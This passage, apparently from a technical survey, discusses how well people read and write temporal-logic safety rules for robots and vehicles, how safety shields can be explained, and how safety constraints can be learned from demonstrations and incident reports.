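Reading rules was easier than writing them in every group, which is encouraging for auditors. The most common writing error was leaving out "always" (G). For example, the underwater vehicle's abort rule, G (leak ⇒ G abort), becomes G (leak ⇒ abort) if the writer forgets the second "always".

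Suppose the vehicle detects a leak at steps 2 and 3 and aborts, but the leak stops at step 4 and the vehicle dives again. This satisfies the shorter formula, because the vehicle was aborting at every step with a leak. It violates the correct formula, which requires the vehicle to keep aborting from step 2 onwards. An auditor could easily approve the shorter formula because it reads naturally in English as "whenever there is a leak, abort".

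People reading formulas most often misunderstood "until", according to the researchers' counts. Many participants wrongly thought that φ U ψ lets φ continue forever without ψ ever happening. Suppose a rule requires a car to wait until another car has left the junction. If the other car breaks down there and never leaves, the waiting car violates the formula despite having done nothing wrong. A reader with this misconception would not expect the violation. In their summary, however, the researchers say the most common error was attaching a correct condition to the wrong moment.

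Earlier studies of Z, another specification language, found similar problems. In one that Siu and colleagues describe, students on a specification course recognised the symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

### Breaking a formula into levels

Dividing long formulas into named parts can make them easier to read. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested this with a robot arm that sorts blocks. In one task, the robot places a circle, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The ordinary formula lists all four placements together and adds conditions such as "do not pick up the heart until the star is in place". The top line of the hierarchical version is "first A, then B, then C". The lines below it define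 A as placing the circle, B as placing the diamond and the star, and C as placing the heart.

Participants saw a formula and chose which of four English descriptions matched it. They were right 65.0% of the time with ordinary formulas and 86.3% with hierarchical ones, and the average time per question fell from 78.3 to 47.1 seconds.

The improvement is large, but the sample was small and skewed towards good readers. Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a background in science or engineering, then excluded five for low accuracy on these same questions. If those five had guessed at random, the figures for all 25 would be about 57% and 74%. The paired formulas also weren't strictly equivalent, so some of the difference may come from their content. And choosing the right description from four is easier than checking a rule for flaws without knowing whether it has any.

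### Would domain experts do better?

None of these studies tested traffic lawyers, ship's officers or pilots on rules from their own work. The experts who took part were experts in formal logic. Siu and colleagues suggest that auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers might do better because they are trained to look for ways around a rule, and Hurley and colleagues propose testing such people.

Unlike people playing an unfamiliar game, domain experts know which situations occur in practice and have often seen what goes wrong. Many of their checks would also be much easier. A participant judging whether the game's rules are valid has to consider every plan the rules allow, while a lawyer judging the two-second rule only has to compare one number with experience. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that experts can't spot a wrong threshold, and stronger evidence that they can't find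 every loophole by reading.

Familiarity with the subject can also be a disadvantage. In experiments by Vinter and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues describe, computer scientists trained in Z reasoned less strictly when a formula was about real things, relying on what they knew about those things instead of what the formula said. A ship's officer could likewise mistake a faulty crossing rule for the correct one. This may be how the reversed comparison in the 2021 formulas for the collision regulations came to be published. Publishing an ordinary-language description beside each formula makes such errors easier to catch.

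### Checking for contradictions

Software can do some of the auditor's work. A consistency checker looks for a behaviour that satisfies all the rules together, and if there is none, the rules contradict each other. In the capture-the-flag study, such a program could have identified every case in which no plan satisfied the rules. The software that repaired the submarine's shield in Seaquest ran a stronger check by testing whether the submarine could meet every guarantee no matter what its surroundings did.

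Even this kind of check can miss a mistake. Some participants in the study by Greenman and colleagues wrote G(Red) U (not Red), roughly "red is always on until it is off". If the light is on at the start, nothing can satisfy this formula, because the light would have to stay on forever and also go off. The researchers call the formula unsatisfiable, but a light that is off at the start does satisfy it, because the condition after "until" is already met. A checker that accepts any satisfying behaviour would therefore report no problem unless an engineer specified that the light starts on.

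A consistency checker also can't find a rule that is wrong but causes no contradiction. The leak rule without its second "always" is one example, and the drone's formula is another.

Other tools help people write rules. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists LTLMoP, which accepts robot goals in structured English, as well as a graphical interface for planning missions. Since people make more errors when writing formulas than when reading them, these tools could prevent many mistakes. But the English text in the capture-the-flag study didn't make people better at judging what a rule allows.

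### Showing examples

Software could also show people what a rule permits, so that experts can check it using their knowledge of the machine rather than of logic. An engineer who works with underwater vehicles may not notice a missing "always" in a rule, but would probably object to an animation of a leaking vehicle that surfaces, stops leaking and dives again.

Choosing which examples to show is difficult, because an engineer would learn nothing from thousands of harmless ones. Hurley and colleagues suggest using robustness to find behaviours that only just satisfy a rule. For "keep a gap of at least 20 metres", the software would show a car following at exactly 20 metres, and a driving instructor could judge whether that looks safe at the speed shown.

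Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several versions of a rule and asking which one is right, so that people can't simply approve the only one they see. This could be combined with examples. Given both versions of the leak rule, software could search for a behaviour that satisfies one and breaks the other, as the second dive does. Neither study tested examples chosen by software. Hurley and colleagues tested only examples that people made themselves, which tend to leave out the cases those people have overlooked.

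### Explaining what a shield does

Even correct rules can have consequences that nobody wrote down, such as the 93-litre limit for the water tank's valve. An auditor who wants to know what the controller may do therefore has to examine the shield as well as the rules. A shield is usually a huge table that lists the actions permitted in each situation.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this table into small decision trees. In their example, a vehicle is 4 metres from an obstacle, and an operator asks why it may not keep its speed. The explanation has three levels:

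1. The first tree classifies the situation. At a distance of 3 to 10 metres, it is "critical", which means that some actions are safe and others are not.
2. The second tree shows which actions are allowed. Below 5 metres, the vehicle may only brake.
3. The third tree shows what would happen otherwise. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres away after the next step, and even braking then leads to a collision within two more steps.

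The software computes the first tree in advance and the others on request. The researchers tested the method in environments including a simulated motorway, where the shield enforces a distance of 20 metres. The table gives the number of entries in each shield and the number of nodes in the trees.

| Road | Shield | One tree for everything | First tree | Second tree, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
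| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The trees classify every situation in the model exactly as the shield does, so their smaller size does not reduce accuracy. They are smaller partly because they use features that people supply, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle. With these features, the rules can have thresholds in terms an expert uses, such as "below 5 metres, only brake". If the shield's model assumes better brakes than the car has, a driver might notice that 5 metres is too short, although the tree would not show why.

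A binary tree with 57 nodes still has 29 outcomes, and a person who wants to audit the whole shield has to read the second-level trees too. Rieder and colleagues used the number of nodes as their only measure of how easy their explanations are to understand, and left a user study for later. Siu and colleagues found that decision trees did not help their participants, which is a reason to run one. But those trees represented whole sets of rules, and participants had to work out all the consequences themselves. An operator who asks why a car braked has a much narrower question, and the third tree gives a specific sequence of events as the answer.

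## Constraints learned from data, and how they compare

An explanation of a shield covers only the rules that somebody wrote, and people forget to write some. A household robot that makes toast should not break the plates, but few owners would think to tell it so. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue for learning constraints from demonstrations. Its method, a form of inverse constrained reinforcement learning, looks for rewards that an expert could have earned but gave up, and attributes the loss to a constraint.

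### How the inference works

Suppose a delivery robot moves on a grid of nine cells, one cell up, down, left or right at a time. It has to get from S to G in as few moves as possible, and there is a hole in the floor at X.

| A | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |
| S | X | G |

The learning program knows the reward, which is −1 per move, and has one demonstration, S–D–E–F–G. It doesn't know about the hole.

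1. **Train without a constraint.** The robot learns the route S–X–G, which takes two moves. The demonstrator took four.
2. **Find the constraint that best separates the two.** The robot enters X and the demonstrator doesn't, so the program forbids X.
3. **Retrain under that constraint.** The shortest remaining route is the demonstrator's.
4. **Repeat** until the robot no longer gains reward by doing something the demonstrator avoided.

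Let J(π, r) be the average total reward of a policy π, J(π, c) the amount by which it breaks a candidate constraint c, and π_E the demonstrator's policy. Kim and colleagues want the policy that solves

maximise J(π, r), subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c.

In step 2, the program picks the c that maximizes the sum of J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) over all the policies π trained so far. After the first round, this sum is 1 for forbidding X, 0 for S, G and the top row, and −1 for D, E and F.

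Kim and colleagues prove that, if the true constraint is among the candidates, then with enough rounds the program finds a constraint under which the robot gets at least as much reward as the demonstrator and violates the true constraint at most slightly more. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) applies the same two loops, one choosing the constraint and one retraining the policy, to control barrier functions.

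The program also has to know the reward. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. If the demonstrator had taken the longer route for the view, the program would still have concluded that X was forbidden.

### What demonstrations leave out

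A second hole at B would have produced the same demonstration, because the demonstrator had no reason to go there anyway. Similarly, lorry drivers who take the motorway don't reveal that a bridge on a slower side road is too weak to carry them.

In practice, the program may forbid the whole top row, whether or not it contains a hole. Robots usually explore a little at random during training, so this one sometimes enters the top row, which the demonstrator never does. Kim and colleagues warn that such constraints forbid everything the demonstrator didn't do, rather than only what is unsafe.

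Their remedy is to combine demonstrations of several tasks. A trip from S to C by way of A and B would show that the top row is safe. But their condition for recovering a constraint exactly requires as many different expert policies as there are state-action pairs. For nine cells and four moves, that is 36 policies, and the constraint must lower the reward that each one earns.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the sets of forbidden cells that remain possible after each step of learning on a 25-cell grid. Before any demonstrations, there are about 34 million possible sets. Four demonstrations of safe routes leave 256, because every cell on a safe route must be safe. The researchers then listed every route that would have been better by the demonstrator's own objective. Each of these must contain at least one forbidden cell, which cuts the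 number of sets to three. No further demonstration could distinguish between the three, because no better route passes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

They also prove a general limit. If a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per time step, for example, the program can learn with certainty only about the outer 10 centimetres of a forbidden area. A route that goes deeper passes through several forbidden points, and the program can't determine which of them made the route unsafe. When the demonstrator is minimizing distance, the program learns nothing from straight stretches of a demonstration, since no shorter route exists.

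Real people also don't take the best possible route. In a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated routes whose cost was more than 10% lower than the human's as certainly forbidden, and gave those closer in cost a lower probability of being forbidden. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments.

### The 2022 motorway benchmark

Liu and colleagues built the first common benchmark for these methods. One part uses drone recordings of German motorways, split into 3,041 short scenarios. A program controls one car, and the others follow their recorded paths. The hidden constraints were a maximum speed of 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars.

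The researchers trained an expert program with the true limits and recorded its driving to use as demonstrations. They did not use the recorded drivers because nobody knows what constraints those drivers were following, so the inferred limits could not have been checked. They then used four methods to infer the limits from the demonstrations. The table shows how often the resulting cars broke the limits in test runs.

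| Method | Broke the speed limit | Broke the distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| GACL, which adds a learned penalty to the reward | 14% | 19% |
| BC2L, which trains a classifier to tell expert from learner | 33% | 33% |
| MECL, which finds the single most likely constraint | 31% | 41% |
| VICRL, which keeps a range of possible constraints | 24% | 31% |

GACL broke the limits least, but its cars left the road much more often and earned far less reward. These results are poor for two constraints that a person could write in one line each. However, they are four years old, and the benchmark was designed to show the gap between learned and true constraints.

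Learned constraints are hard to judge by behaviour. On the benchmark's 49-cell grids, most methods produced robots that moved much like the expert, but the inferred constraints differed significantly from the true ones and were usually too large. In a simulated robot task from the same benchmark, violations rose as more of the demonstrations broke the constraint.

The written limits also had problems. Liu and colleagues considered speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but in many scenarios the car was already going faster at the start. They also tried minimum distances of 40 metres and 60 metres, which is a two-second gap at the average speed. Even the program that was given these limits drove badly, because it kept leaving the road to preserve the gap.

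### More recent methods

*DRIVE* combines written limits with one learned constraint. The written limits cap speed at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and acceleration at 5 m/s², and require a 10-metre gap to the vehicle ahead. The learned constraint uses a function φ that gives low scores to changes in position and speed that are common in the recordings. The planner may make only changes with φ ≤ 0.05.

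Its researchers trained it on one set of recordings from urban intersections and tested it on roundabouts and motorways without retraining. They report that it broke the learned constraint 0.0% of the time. This figure is little evidence of safety, because φ is the program's own estimate of normal driving. The collision constraint is more informative, and its violation rate was 4.7% at roundabouts and 4.6% on motorways. The only speed limit the paper lists also suits a town better than a motorway.

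Earlier methods often needed examples of unsafe behaviour or let the robot try unsafe actions while learning. The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) needs neither. It takes a short stretch of an expert's demonstration, changes the actions slightly and predicts the outcome with a learned model of the robot's motion. If the altered version would have earned more reward, the method treats it as probably forbidden, because the expert would have chosen it if it were safe. That inference is certain only if the expert was perfect and the predictions are right.

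On five simulated robots, the method reduced violations by 35% to 97% compared with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also had access to possibly unsafe runs. A four-legged robot still broke its constraint in about 15 of every 1,000 time steps.

Less cautious learning methods allow some risk by design. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) balances caution against behaviour that earns much higher reward but may include unsafe steps. Demonstrations alone don't determine how much risk is acceptable, so someone still has to decide.

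### Learned rules that people can read

The constraints above are mostly neural networks or maps. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) produces formulas instead. The paper's program describes every recorded moment by features such as speed and distance to the road's edge. It picks a feature, finds the intervals in which the recorded values cluster, and repeats this with other features inside each interval. The resulting boxes contain normal behaviour, and the formula forbids everything outside them.

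The program then trains a controller and deletes clauses that the controller rarely breaks, because breaking them apparently brings no benefit. In a small navigation example, this reduced six clauses to one.

From recorded motorway drivers, the program learned a formula that forbids:

- driving slower than 20.67 metres per second (74 km/h) or faster than 47.47 (171 km/h)
- coming within 18.83 metres of the vehicle ahead or behind in the same lane
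- staying in the right lane when the left lane is clear for about 345 metres ahead and 326 metres behind

All three rules are open to objection. A car that slows down for a traffic jam breaks the speed rule. At 30 metres per second, the distance rule allows a gap of 0.6 seconds, or 18 metres, while RSS with the values from the earlier example requires 103 metres. The lane rule pushes cars to the left, and Baert and colleagues themselves call it debatable.

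These rules describe what the recorded drivers did, which may differ from what is safe or legal. According to Liu and colleagues, the recorded motorways had no speed limit, so 171 km/h wasn't necessarily speeding. But if drivers habitually tailgate or drive at 130 km/h on a road with a limit of 120, the same method would learn to allow it.

### Runway rules from incident reports

Ordinary traffic contains few accidents, so Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, also use reports of accidents and near misses. Their system, published in March 2026, learns when two aircraft at an airport are in danger of colliding. It works as follows:

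1. Experts fix a vocabulary of 13 predicates, such as "is landing on this runway" and "is crossing this runway".
2. A language model turns each incident report into facts in this vocabulary. A model that can read images does the same for maps of routine airport traffic.
3. The system pairs each report with a routine scene. A search program looks for a logical rule that flags the incident but not the routine scene, and the system discards the pair if there is none.
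4. The system combines the remaining pairs one at a time. It keeps a new pair only if some set of rules still classifies every example correctly, removing individual examples if necessary.
5. It deletes any rule that explains fewer than a fifth as many incidents as the best-supported rule.

The final set has 15 rules. One rule is that two aircraft are in danger if one is landing on a runway that the other is crossing.

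The researchers tested the rules on 38 scenarios, 28 of them real incidents, with 44 dangerous pairs of aircraft and 44 harmless ones. They measured F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that are dangerous) and recall (the share of dangerous pairs flagged): F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model writes the rules directly | 70.4% |
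| One search over all the extracted facts | 50.8% |
| World2Rules | 94.0% |

World2Rules flagged no harmless pairs but missed 5 of the 44 dangerous ones. With 10 incident reports instead of 300, it missed 28. The consistency checks helped, because the single search used the same predicates and did much worse. The comparison with the language model, GPT-4o from 2024, is less useful today because of the model's age.

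The vocabulary limits what the system can learn. None of the 13 predicates describes speed, distance or time, so the rule about crossing treats a landing aircraft 10 seconds away the same as one two minutes away. If a new kind of danger depends on something the experts left out of the vocabulary, the system can't learn a rule for it from more reports.

### Tests on the same task

Few experiments compare written and learned constraints directly, and none described here was designed mainly to do so. The closest is an experiment in simulated mazes, in which Zhang and colleagues gave the same kind of planner either the true map of forbidden areas or a learned one. The table shows the share of time each robot spent inside a forbidden area.

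| Maze | True map | Learned by Zhang and colleagues' method | Learned by ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Even with the true map, the robot sometimes entered forbidden areas because it cut corners while following its planned route. The learned maps were worse in every maze.

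Wang and colleagues also wrote a set of runway rules by hand in the same vocabulary, and these rules classified every test case correctly. They wrote them to check that the vocabulary could describe the scenarios, so this wasn't a fair comparison.

Baert and colleagues found the opposite on recorded motorway traffic. Cars trained with the learned formula crashed less, left the road less and earned more reward than cars trained with a hand-designed reward. But the hand-designed reward only penalised collisions and leaving the road, and was not a written constraint on speed or distance, so the result is mainly more evidence against putting safety into the reward.

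The researchers drew the forbidden areas in the mazes themselves, so the "written" constraint was right by definition. Lawyers who write traffic rules don't know the correct constraint in advance. In a fairer test, experts would write rules for an unfamiliar task, an algorithm would learn other rules from recordings, and both sets would be judged on accidents that were new to the experts and absent from the recordings.

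### Where each approach is stronger

Learning constraints from data avoids the work of writing a specification, but someone has to collect demonstrations, choose features and usually supply the reward. World2Rules also required people to label runways by hand. Learning probably saves the most work for rules that people follow easily but struggle to state, such as how much room to leave beside a nervous cyclist.

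Demonstrations can reveal constraints that nobody thought to write, like the one about the plates, but a general written rule can do better with objects that nobody foresaw. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes five written rules that limit a learned driver. One uses radar to stop the car from driving into obstacles on its planned path. Radar detects any solid object, so the rule also covers animals and debris that the car's vision system has no category for.

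Written rules also have an advantage with rare dangers, because people can work out the consequences of an event that isn't in any recording. RSS allows for the lead vehicle's hardest braking whether or not anyone has recorded it. Incident reports narrow this advantage, but only for accidents that have happened and been described well enough.

A shield could enforce a learned constraint as strictly as a written one, but the proof would only show that the car obeys what the program learned. Wang and colleagues prove that their rules never flag a routine example that the system accepted, but this proof doesn't cover new traffic. Writing a rule doesn't guarantee compliance either. In Barez, Hasanbieg and Abbate (2023), *System III*, experts' limits are logical formulas, but the robot only receives extra reward for predicted compliance. It satisfied the constraints 95% of the time, more often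 than the methods it was compared with, but not often enough for a rule that must never be broken.

A formula is easier to check than a neural network, whether a person or a program wrote the formula. But learned formulas can be long, and the experiments with human readers suggest that people would miss many of their consequences.

Learned constraints often reflect the task they were learned from, although constraints should in principle carry over to other tasks. Baert and colleagues taught a simulated robot either to reach a goal or to push a box there, avoiding hazards in both cases. On the goal task, the robot earned an average reward of 13.9 with rules learned from that task, but only 0.5 with rules learned from pushing, because those were too restrictive. Rules learned from the goal task roughly doubled the violations when the robot pushed a box. A written rule such as "stay out of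 the hazard" applies to both tasks unchanged.

### Combining the two

Engineers can write the form of a rule and fit only its numbers to data. Zhang and colleagues tested this on robots that must not go below some position on a line. Given the form of the constraint and one demonstration, their program estimated the limit as −2.98 for one robot and −2.05 for another. The true limit was −3 for both, so the second estimate was too strict by almost a unit. A person can easily check such an estimate because it is a single number. In a rule about following distance, the fitted number might be the gap in seconds, and a regulator could raise it if the recorded drivers had followed too closely.

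People can also give feedback on individual cases. A driving instructor who can't define "cutting in" could watch 50 lane changes and mark the unacceptable ones, and a program could fit the thresholds to those labels. Unlike ordinary demonstrations, the cases can include simulated dangerous maneuvers that nobody has performed on a real road.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggests going further in the Alignment Newsletter, where he considers fuzzy specifications the real challenge for formal verification in AI alignment. His idea came from a method by Greg Anderson and colleagues, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, which improves a controller in a loop:

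1. Engineers write a simple controller by hand, together with a set of safe states that it provably never leaves, even in the worst case.
2. A neural network learns to imitate this controller. The combined controller uses the network's action if every possible outcome stays inside the safe set, and the simple controller's action otherwise.
3. Training improves the network.
4. Software converts the improved controller back into a simple one and proves a new safe set for it. The loop then starts again.

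An ordinary shield has to work for any controller, while this one only has to cover the states that the current controller can reach, so it is easier to compute and can permit more actions. In simple simulated control tasks, the method learned to earn high rewards with no safety violations.

In Anderson and colleagues' method, software proves that each new safe set meets a fixed definition of safety. Shah proposes that human feedback could help establish these sets and update them over time, so that nobody has to define safety completely at the start. He describes the result as "an expanding whitelist of states which the policy is allowed to visit". A drone might be allowed at first to fly over one empty field, and its operators could add the neighbouring fields after reviewing its flights.

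This would suit rules such as "don't disturb people", which are hard to define but easier to judge case by case. It would also keep the system out of new states until someone approves them. But people would struggle to judge whether the drone can always stay within the approved states. An operator may approve a position over a lake because nobody is there to disturb, without noticing that the drone would lack the battery to fly back. Software would have to check this using a written model of the drone and the wind.
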